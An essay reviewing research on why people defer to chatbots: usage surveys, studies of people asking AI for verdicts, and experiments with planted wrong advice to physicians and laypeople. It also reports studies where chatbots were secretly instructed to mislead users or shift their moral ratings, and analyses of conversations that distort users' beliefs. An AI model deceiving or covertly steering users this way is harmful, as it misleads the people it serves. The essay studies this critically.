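| | Divination | Charisma | Habit | Mostly earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Users follow it if they can't check it | Users follow it if they feel close to the chatbot | Users follow it if checking takes effort | Users mostly reject it if they know better |
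| Learning that an answer came from an AI | Raises belief, since no interested person chose the answer | Matters only if they already admire that AI | Raises belief, since people assume machines are accurate | Matters only as a clue to accuracy |
| Not understanding how the AI works | Raises belief | Makes little difference | Makes little difference | Makes little difference, or lowers belief |
| Mistakes that users notice | Users excuse them | Users excuse a few, then lose faith | Users check for a while, then stop | Trust falls on similar questions |
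| Changes in design | Visible tailoring lowers trust | Warmth and memory raise trust | Making users check lowers deference | Showing error rates brings trust into line with accuracy |

All four views are consistent with people following some wrong advice, though they differ on who will follow it and when. They differ more sharply on opacity. Only the divination view, as Keane presents it, predicts that people will believe a machine more because they can't understand it, although someone who bases that view on detachment alone could drop the prediction.

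How much any of this matters depends on how often people ask chatbots for judgements on personal questions in the first place.

### Guidance, support and prophecy

Anthropic looked at about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In roughly 6 per cent of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27 per cent of these requests, careers 26 per cent and relationships 12 per cent. Relationship questions like the woman's about her boyfriend therefore account for about one conversation in 140.

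That 6 per cent only roughly measures oracle use, because it includes people who wanted a list of options and probably leaves out people who asked what someone's text message meant. Among these users, 22 per cent mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. The most common purpose was searching for information, and one in ten used them for emotional support.

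The last figure has since acquired a more exciting meaning. When Fortune republished Keane and Tewari's article, it chose the headline *The GPT Oracle* (2026) and added that one in ten Americans "are reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". Pew didn't ask about prophecy. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day may get emotional support without asking it to judge or decide anything, and someone who asks it whether to quit her job may not think of that as emotional support. The article itself describes the 10 per cent more accurately, as people using chatbots for emotional support or companionship. (Pew's figure for companionship alone, according to The Next Web, was 4 per cent.)

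### Eight ways to ask

Researchers can measure oracle use directly only by reading what people type. Cheng and colleagues sorted personal questions into four tasks. For each task, they described one role that makes the chatbot an oracle and one that doesn't.

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer: "List common reasons for procrastination" |
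| Judging what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

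The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assign each message to one of the eight roles or to none. Two human experts sorted 219 messages, and they agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Messages that only described a feeling or a situation didn't count, even if the user was hoping for advice.

People can use a chatbot in some of the oracle roles with very little reverence for it. A man who asks for a text message saying he can't come to dinner has already made the decision and is only saving himself some typing. People would also normally ask a friend "Why do I keep procrastinating?", and hardly anyone would ask a friend to list common reasons for procrastination. The typology is useful for recording how much of the work a user's wording hands over, but people can hand over work without believing that the chatbot is wise.

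### What the chat logs contain

Cheng and colleagues applied the typology to about 68,000 messages from two public collections. WildChat covers conversations with ChatGPT between February 2023 and May 2024, and ThoughtTrace covers conversations with more recent models in 2026. Even after the researchers filtered WildChat for personal content, only 18 per cent of its messages fitted any of the eight roles, compared with 38 per cent in ThoughtTrace.

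When people asked about beliefs (what something meant, or whether someone was in the right), they used the oracle form more than 90 per cent of the time in both collections. Ordinary English usage could explain this figure more easily than the study's others. When people were choosing what to do, they asked the chatbot to decide 44 per cent of the time in WildChat and 45 per cent in ThoughtTrace. The rest of the time they asked for options or likely consequences. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to offer the same kind of help to people thinking of leaving a boyfriend.

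The researchers also recruited 52 Americans who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of personal questions in oracle form rose fairly steadily from one three-month period to the next. Its correlation with time was r = 0.80, where 1 would be a perfectly straight upward line. Requests for interpretations and decisions rose, while requests for options fell.

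A correlation of 0.80 indicates a steady rise but doesn't measure its size. As a share of all messages, oracle use rose from 7.3 per cent in the first period to 13.0 per cent in the last, a trend that could be due to chance (r = 0.42, p = 0.11). The first period is also a poor baseline because it contains only 82 messages from three people, about six of which were oracle use. The last period contains 23,714 messages from all 52 people.

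The donors weren't typical users either. The researchers sought people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Oracle use may well be rising among such people, and WildChat, which has many more users, also suggests a rise in interpretations and evaluations. But neither source shows how common oracle use is among the general public.

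The trend also differed by subject. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a donor's message about work or learning asked for a decision rose by about 35 per cent a year. Messages about relationships showed no such rise. Requests to judge whether something was right or appropriate became more common in both groups of messages.

### What users think they are asking

Before the donors saw any analysis of their messages, they ranked the ways they used chatbots. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions fourth, but it came first. They ranked gathering information to make their own judgement second, but it came second to last.

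Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't notice how much they use chatbots as oracles. But the donors may have remembered their purpose, while Gemini classified their wording. A woman who types "Should I quit?" may intend to treat the reply as one view among several. If so, she would be telling the truth when she says she uses ChatGPT to think things through. This would fit with the 83 per cent of donors who said they gained new perspectives or possibilities from personal use.

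All but one of the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and about two-thirds expressed surprise. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote about asking the chatbot what to think or do. When asked for one change they would make, 19 of the 52 said they would rely on chatbots less in this way. The report's labels may have influenced that answer, because it had just sorted their messages under "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want to identify with the first.

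Their reasons for asking were mostly practical. Eighty-one per cent said AI was available when they needed it, and 65 per cent said it was faster or easier than asking a person. This roughly fits the habit view, although people may misjudge why they believe what they are told. One donor, however, described something closer to deference, saying that under stress or before big decisions, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me".

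### Asking an AI and asking a person

Oracle use may not be specific to chatbots, since people might bring the same kind of question to anyone who will listen. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment in which 520 Americans each chose a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer or contact a friend they had lost touch with. About half discussed it with an AI system. The others thought they were talking to another participant but were really talking to one of the same AI models, which had instructions to play a human and replied after a realistic delay.

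People who knew they were talking to an AI used the oracle form in 20.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 11.1 per cent for people who thought they had a human partner. Requests for a decision accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Still, 51 per cent of those who thought they were talking to a person sent at least one oracle message, so people also ask humans for verdicts.

The cause of the difference is unclear. The two groups had different beliefs about their partner, but they also received different replies, because a model pretending to be a stranger on the internet doesn't write like an assistant. When an assistant lays out a confident case for taking the job, the user is likely to ask "So should I take it?" The cleanest comparison is the first message, which participants wrote before they had seen any reply. The figures for that message were 29.7 per cent for the AI and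 26.4 per cent for the supposed human, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.40). However, with 520 participants, a true gap of as much as 11 points would also be compatible with that result. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether people ask for verdicts because of the label "AI" or because of the way AI systems reply. A separate analysis in the same paper suggests that the model's behaviour plays a part.

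The participants also said which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. They changed their leanings by about the same amount whether they thought their partner was an AI or a person, and they rated the two about equally trustworthy. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment had a similar result. Participants who sent at least one oracle message did change their leanings more than those who sent none, but they may have asked for a verdict because they were less sure to begin with.

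One result favours the charisma view. Before the conversation, participants in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI, and a language model rated how warm each one was. Participants whose metaphors were warmer by one standard deviation had 55 per cent higher odds of sending an oracle message. If people asked for verdicts because they saw AI as a cold, impartial machine, warmer metaphors should have gone with lower odds. The association may not be causal, though, because people who already enjoy asking chatbots for advice might choose warmer metaphors as a result.

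### Users who submit to a chatbot

Very few users explicitly place a chatbot above themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions. They also looked for conditions that might make this more likely, including one they called authority projection.

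The researchers had Claude rate authority projection on a scale from none to severe. "You're the expert on this" would count as mild, "you know better than me" as moderate, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as severe. Severe cases occurred in slightly more than one in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, would have at least 10,000 severe cases daily.

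Sharma and colleagues also examined what role the chatbot played in 539 conversations that their method had flagged for authority projection. Users most often treated it as an expert or mentor, sometimes with a title such as "Sensei". Treating it as a god or spiritual authority was less common. Some users addressed it as "Master", but several of these exchanges look like role-play, which doesn't necessarily mean the user believes what Claude says outside the game. The method also flagged many conversations in which the user wanted Claude to be the servant.

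Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, those with more severe authority projection more often contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Overall, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in about one in 2,000 conversations and to have taken actions they regretted in about one in 5,600. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to go back and tell it.

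Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent for software development. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started sending feedback. Users also gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so many of them seem to have liked being told what to think at the time.

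The more lurid descriptions may be exaggerated. Claude wrote them as summaries of groups of similar conversations, so that no researcher had to read private chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that summaries from this kind of tool sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. The percentages are probably less affected, because Claude could rate a conversation "none", and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time.

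Many users also argue with the chatbot. In Anthropic's guidance study, users pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent for other subjects. A Zande husband who disliked the poison oracle's verdict could look for a reason why the oracle had failed, but he couldn't change the verdict by arguing.

### Distrust among the people who ask

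Americans as a whole do not seem to be in awe of AI. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. About six in ten had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Most people who never used chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason.

Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to seek emotional support from chatbots, but they were also the most pessimistic about its effects. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that their rate of use is twice the national average. In a separate Pew survey in June 2026, 49 per cent of under-30s thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for support with loneliness. Among all adults, 39 per cent thought so and 19 per cent thought chatbots did more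 to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*.

The pessimists and the users may be partly different people, but the same person can distrust OpenAI, worry about what AI will do to society and still believe ChatGPT's answer about a rash. Skitka's flight experiment showed that general attitudes to the technology are a poor guide to what people do with a particular reply. When Gottfried and colleagues asked a question closer to everyday use, about three in ten adults said chatbots helped to keep them informed, and only 5 per cent said chatbots made them less informed.

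This combination is hard to explain if authority requires reverence. It fits the habit view, on which people can defer to a chatbot without thinking highly of it. It is also compatible with earned trust, if people judge chatbots separately on each kind of question. Proponents of the charisma view can still say that a minority of devoted users would barely affect a national average.

### Religious people and moral advice

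If chatbots gain authority the way oracles or prophets do, religious belief might affect who grants it. Believers may find a chatbot familiar because they already consult a source of wisdom they can't see, or they may reject it as a rival.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. For self-rated religiosity, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.27. These associations are modest. Squaring the correlations shows that religiosity accounts for about 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in how often people seek this advice.

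Religious people sought moral advice more often in general, including from sources unrelated to religion or AI. This tendency statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the association between religiosity and seeking moral advice from chatbots in the first study, and 45 per cent in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on morality accounted for a little over 20 per cent in each. But in the second study, religious people were not detectably more likely to hold that belief once the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. Seeing chatbots as human-like and valuing deference to authority made no detectable contribution once the other factors were in the model.

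The surveys can't show whether people ask a chatbot for moral advice because they consider it an authority, or come to consider it one after asking for a while. As they stand, the results give the divination view little support, because they suggest that believers consult chatbots mainly for the same reason they consult their friends.

Earlier research comes closer to showing an effect of awe. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes studies in which people who had God in mind became more willing to take an AI system's recommendation over one from their peers. Keisha Cutright, one of the researchers, suggests that companies could get the same effect with "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind". Her interest is in marketing, however, and people need much less trust to accept a product recommendation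 than a verdict on their marriage.

Some believers turn to chatbots because human religious authorities have let them down. ABC News describes a family in Chennai, India, who lost a 27-year-old woman in a car crash. After a well-known guru told her mother that karma had caused the death, the family turned to ChatGPT, which they found easier to talk to because it didn't judge them. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, says that sexual abuse scandals and a wider distrust of clergy have led people to see chatbots as less biased. This is close to Boyer's idea of detachment, except that here the chatbot looks better by comparison with particular people who had lost their listeners' trust.

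## Whether users follow chatbots that are wrong

People should rely on a chatbot less when its advice is bad if the earned-trust view is right, but the quality of the advice should matter much less if the habit view is right. Researchers have tested this by planting wrong answers and counting how many people accept them. The counts are often high, but they are weaker evidence of a bad habit than they seem.

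### Doctors who receive flawed advice

Doctors are useful to test because they often know enough to catch a mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw a version with deliberate errors in three of the six.

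Physicians given the unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given the flawed set. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it got about 62 per cent of the others right.

It is hard to say how much of this shortfall was automation bias, because the trial had no group working without AI. A physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have lacked the help that the other group got from the right ones, and might have scored 62 per cent on those cases.

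Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by asking physicians for an answer before showing them any advice. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer from CORA, a program that uses a language model and cites medical texts, and could change their own answer without being told whether CORA was right.

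The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They switched to the right answer 64 per cent of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 per cent). They were therefore much more likely to follow good advice than bad, as the earned-trust view predicts, but they still accepted many of CORA's mistakes.

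Physicians accepted CORA's mistakes more often when they thought its sources supported them. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, the usual account of automation bias, in which people don't check, doesn't fit very well, because the study required every physician to rate every source, and these physicians misjudged evidence they had looked at.

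Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

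Doctors tend not to think they defer to AI. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it", but three of the trainees recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real clinics, some by doctors who had a chatbot's help with the consultation and some by doctors who didn't, and found no systematic difference. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. Nobody had planted errors in its suggestions to see whether the doctors would catch them.

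### Wrong answers to factual questions

Laypeople asked about obscure facts have much less knowledge to rely on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some participants could consult a language model, which was wrong almost every time.

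In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people with it 6 per cent. In another experiment, which also measured confidence, people with the AI got 10 per cent of the questions right, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. But those with the AI were much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30.

Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. On those terms, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI declined 2 per cent of the time and were right about 17 per cent of the time, so they lost roughly six cents a question. Their average confidence was 74, so they would have expected to make money.

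With the payments, participants consulted the AI for 4.9 of the six questions on average, down from 5.4 without them, and their accuracy rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Their confidence hardly changed, so it seems more likely that they made more effort once mistakes cost them money than that they became more doubtful of the AI. This explanation supports the habit view.

Participants in these experiments didn't know the AI's advice was wrong, so following it could have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was wrong. But when they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question and often got the others right. Someone used to chatbots like these had some reason to expect a right answer.

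Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this kind of deference "cognitive surrender". In three experiments with more than 1,300 people (according to Wharton Executive Education, 2026), they secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. The effect size for accurate versus faulty AI was 0.81 (Cohen's h), which is about the gap between getting 70 per cent of questions right and getting 31 per cent right. People who consulted the AI also became more confident, even when its answers had misled them. Paying participants for accuracy and giving them feedback on each question didn't remove the effect. It was larger among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems).

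### How accurate people think chatbots are

It is reasonable to follow a source that is usually right, so it matters whether people know how often chatbots are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, most with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, people who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

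The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models computed for their own answers, which users don't normally see. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants' estimates were higher for the right one about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50. The models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

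In a second set of experiments, the models wrote long and short explanations for the same answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but were no better at telling which answers were right.

The size of the overestimate may not apply to everyday use. The models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover the models' full range of confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone used to asking chatbots easier questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy here, even if their expectations were not far wrong in general.

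### When always deferring is the better policy

As in Skitka's flight experiment, relying on an aid can be sensible but look foolish to someone who counts only the errors that reliance causes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants could follow or override AI advice that was right on 75 per cent of trials. The table compares what they did per 100 trials with what would have happened if they had always followed the advice.

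| | Advice right (75 trials) | Advice wrong (25 trials) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Followed 54, overrode 21 | Followed 15, overrode 10 | At most 64 |
| Always following | Followed 75 | Followed 25 | 75 |

Participants would have made at least 11 more correct decisions overall if they had always deferred to the AI. On the 25 trials with wrong advice, they avoided the AI's mistake ten times, while a person who always deferred would have repeated it every time. A researcher who looked only at those trials might conclude that such a person had severe automation bias.

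As in the track-record example, overriding advice on two-option questions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden advice is wrong. These participants were a little better than chance at choosing what to override, but under a third of the advice they overrode (9.7 out of 30.5) was wrong. Similarly, when participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33 per cent of the time, but the model's would have been right 39 per cent.

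This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. By overriding the AI, the participants avoided about ten mistakes and made about 21, so overriding it would be better than always following it if the mistakes they avoided were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the ones they made. That could easily be true in medicine, where following one piece of dangerous advice may do more harm than ignoring several useful ones.

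The physicians who used CORA also made more errors by ignoring it than by following it. They kept 61 wrong answers that CORA would have corrected, and gave up 17 right answers because of its mistakes. CORA was right in 87.5 per cent of the cases, so always adopting its answer would have raised their score by about five points. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes other trials in which physicians working with a language model did no better than the model alone. In one of them, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 didn't detectably improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself.

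By planting a wrong answer, an experimenter can therefore show that someone made a mistake, but not that the person's policy of trusting the source was bad. To show that, the experiment has to give people some way to know that the source is unreliable.

### Experiments that vary the chatbot's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied how reliable a chatbot was and whether people could find out. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

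In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. Students adopted its answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong.

Students relied less on the chatbot when its record was worse, as they should if trust is earned, but reliance was still 61 per cent after it had failed four times out of four. This may be reasonable. Suppose a student's earlier experience with chatbots is worth ten questions, of which the chatbots got eight right. Adding the four failures makes eight out of 14, or 57 per cent, whereas the students' own answers to the final question were right only 51 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that the chatbot's fluent arguments distracted students from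 its record.

The second experiment was the same, except that its 128 students never learned the correct answers, and the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. Later experiments again varied whether participants got feedback, and ended with a question that participants felt sure about, which makes people harder to persuade. In the paper's summary figures, people with feedback followed a reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent.

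The students could in principle have spotted bad advice from the arguments alone. In the no-feedback experiment, an unreliable chatbot had contradicted them when they were confident and right. But the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, where confidence is a poor guide, so the students had little knowledge of their own to test the chatbot against.

These results support parts of both views. People trust the chatbot less when they see evidence of mistakes, which habit alone would not explain. But they relied on it heavily from the first conversation, before it had earned their trust in the experiment, and mostly kept doing so until someone showed them that it was wrong. The woman asking about her boyfriend, like the students without feedback, has no one telling her when the chatbot is wrong.

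Students who got feedback could tell that the unreliable chatbot was often wrong, but not why. They thought it was about equally likely to be making honest mistakes or deliberately deceiving them, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

### Moral advice and whether people notice it

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can't plant a wrong answer in the same way, but they can test whether people follow a source that contradicts itself. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT gave answers both for and against the sacrifice, depending only on how the question was worded. The researchers then showed people one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. As they report in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), when the problem involved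 pushing a stranger off a bridge, 63 per cent approved after reading an answer for the sacrifice, compared with 25 per cent after reading one against it.

Eighty per cent of the 767 participants said they would have made the same judgement without any advice. That figure is weak evidence that they underestimated ChatGPT's influence, because it could be roughly right. If the advice can sway 38 people in 100, about half of them will receive advice that matches what they would have thought anyway, so it would change only about 19 judgements. Stronger evidence is that the judgements people said they would have made on their own also differed according to the advice they had read, in much the same way as their actual judgements. People seem to have adopted ChatGPT's position and mistaken it for their own.

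In the later trolley experiment, which removed the arguments from some of the advice, Krügel and colleagues found another sign of this. People who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated it as more plausible than people who followed identical advice from "a moral advisor" (4.31 versus 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), although they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. The researchers suspect that people followed the advice first and then justified doing so by crediting its argument, since they couldn't credit ChatGPT with authority. If so, asking users whether they defer to a chatbot will underestimate how often they do.

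By the time of that paper, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. But PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study that found biases and inconsistencies in the moral advice of several later models.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such influence lasts. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. If a person's rating was above the midpoint, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating of these acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0. If it was below, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks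 later the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their evidence that people didn't notice the influence is weaker. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and likeable, but someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade her without finding it more convincing.

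In the experiments with factual questions, people relied less on a chatbot after seeing it fail, but moral advice may be different. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had participants discuss everyday moral dilemmas with a language model. They found that neither the model's past performance nor how trustworthy people judged it affected how persuasive it was. In another of their studies, the model's advice seemed to be less persuasive when it gave patently absurd reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

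That is a problem for the earned-trust view, because it suggests that people follow moral advice regardless of the adviser's record. A defender could cite McGrath's point that nobody can check an adviser's record on moral questions, but then trust in a chatbot's moral advice can't rest on its record.

Making a decision before seeing advice only partly protects people from being swayed by it. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff asked people to decide moral dilemmas, gave them advice and asked them to decide again. They were much less likely to stand by their first decision if the advice opposed it, and everyday decisions were among the easiest to overturn.

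## Whether the source or the argument changes minds

Landes and colleagues concluded that people accept a chatbot's advice because each reply seems good enough. If so, it shouldn't matter much who people think is replying. But if they accept the advice because of the chatbot's authority, the same reply should persuade them more when they believe a machine wrote it. Much of the research on this question grew out of attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

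### Rebutting conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories argued with GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described a theory, gave their evidence for it and rated how confident they were that it was true. The chatbot then tried to rebut that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a fact-check of a sample of the chatbot's claims found 99 per cent of them true.

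Committed believers often know far more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, so Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to persuade them had failed because the counterevidence was too thin and too general. But the researchers had also told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI. Perhaps people changed their minds because the source seemed impartial and well informed, which is roughly why Keane thinks chatbots have authority.

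The same researchers tested this by changing features of the conversation one at a time. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,290 Americans, whose confidence in their theory averaged 82 out of 100 at the start. The table shows the average fall in confidence, in points, with the 95 per cent interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data).

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief | 95 per cent interval |
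|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI gave replies about half as long | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

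The result in the last row counts against the view that chatbots change minds mainly through their authority. In that version the chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Only 5.7 per cent of those who had leaned towards their theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5 per cent in the standard version. Unlike the Azande, who didn't expect the poison oracle to give reasons, these participants apparently wanted reasons from a chatbot.

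In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, however, ChatGPT's verdict on the trolley problem was just as effective without an argument. The conspiracy believers had already collected evidence for their view, whereas few people have a considered opinion about whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save others. A bare verdict may be enough for someone who has no firm view, or who badly wants the question settled.

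The version in which people knew that the AI wanted to change their minds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The chatbot might have lost a fair amount of influence when it no longer appeared neutral, and the researchers could have missed it.

People who trusted AI more tended to change their minds somewhat more. In three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello and colleagues had participants rate how much they agreed that they generally trust technologies like ChatGPT. Each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, went with a further fall in belief of about two points. The researchers call this difference modest, since the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. But by the same estimate, it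 would lower belief by 8.5 points more in someone who agreed with the statement than in someone who disagreed, which isn't obviously modest. Trusting people may also differ from distrustful ones in other ways, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. A single message tailored to the participant lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic like cats and dogs. The single message's effect counts against the charisma view, at least for beliefs of this kind, because one message leaves no time for a bond to develop.

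### Changing only the label

A more direct test keeps the chatbot the same and changes what people think it is. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert", though everyone talked to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that most experts reject fell by about 5. Neither the label nor a more human-like style made a detectable difference.

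The deception only partly worked. Of the people told they were meeting an expert, 45 per cent later wrote something that showed they took it for a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. A more serious problem is that experts have authority too. Calling the source an AI worked about as well as calling it an expert, which could be because neither label matters or because people trust both sources about equally.

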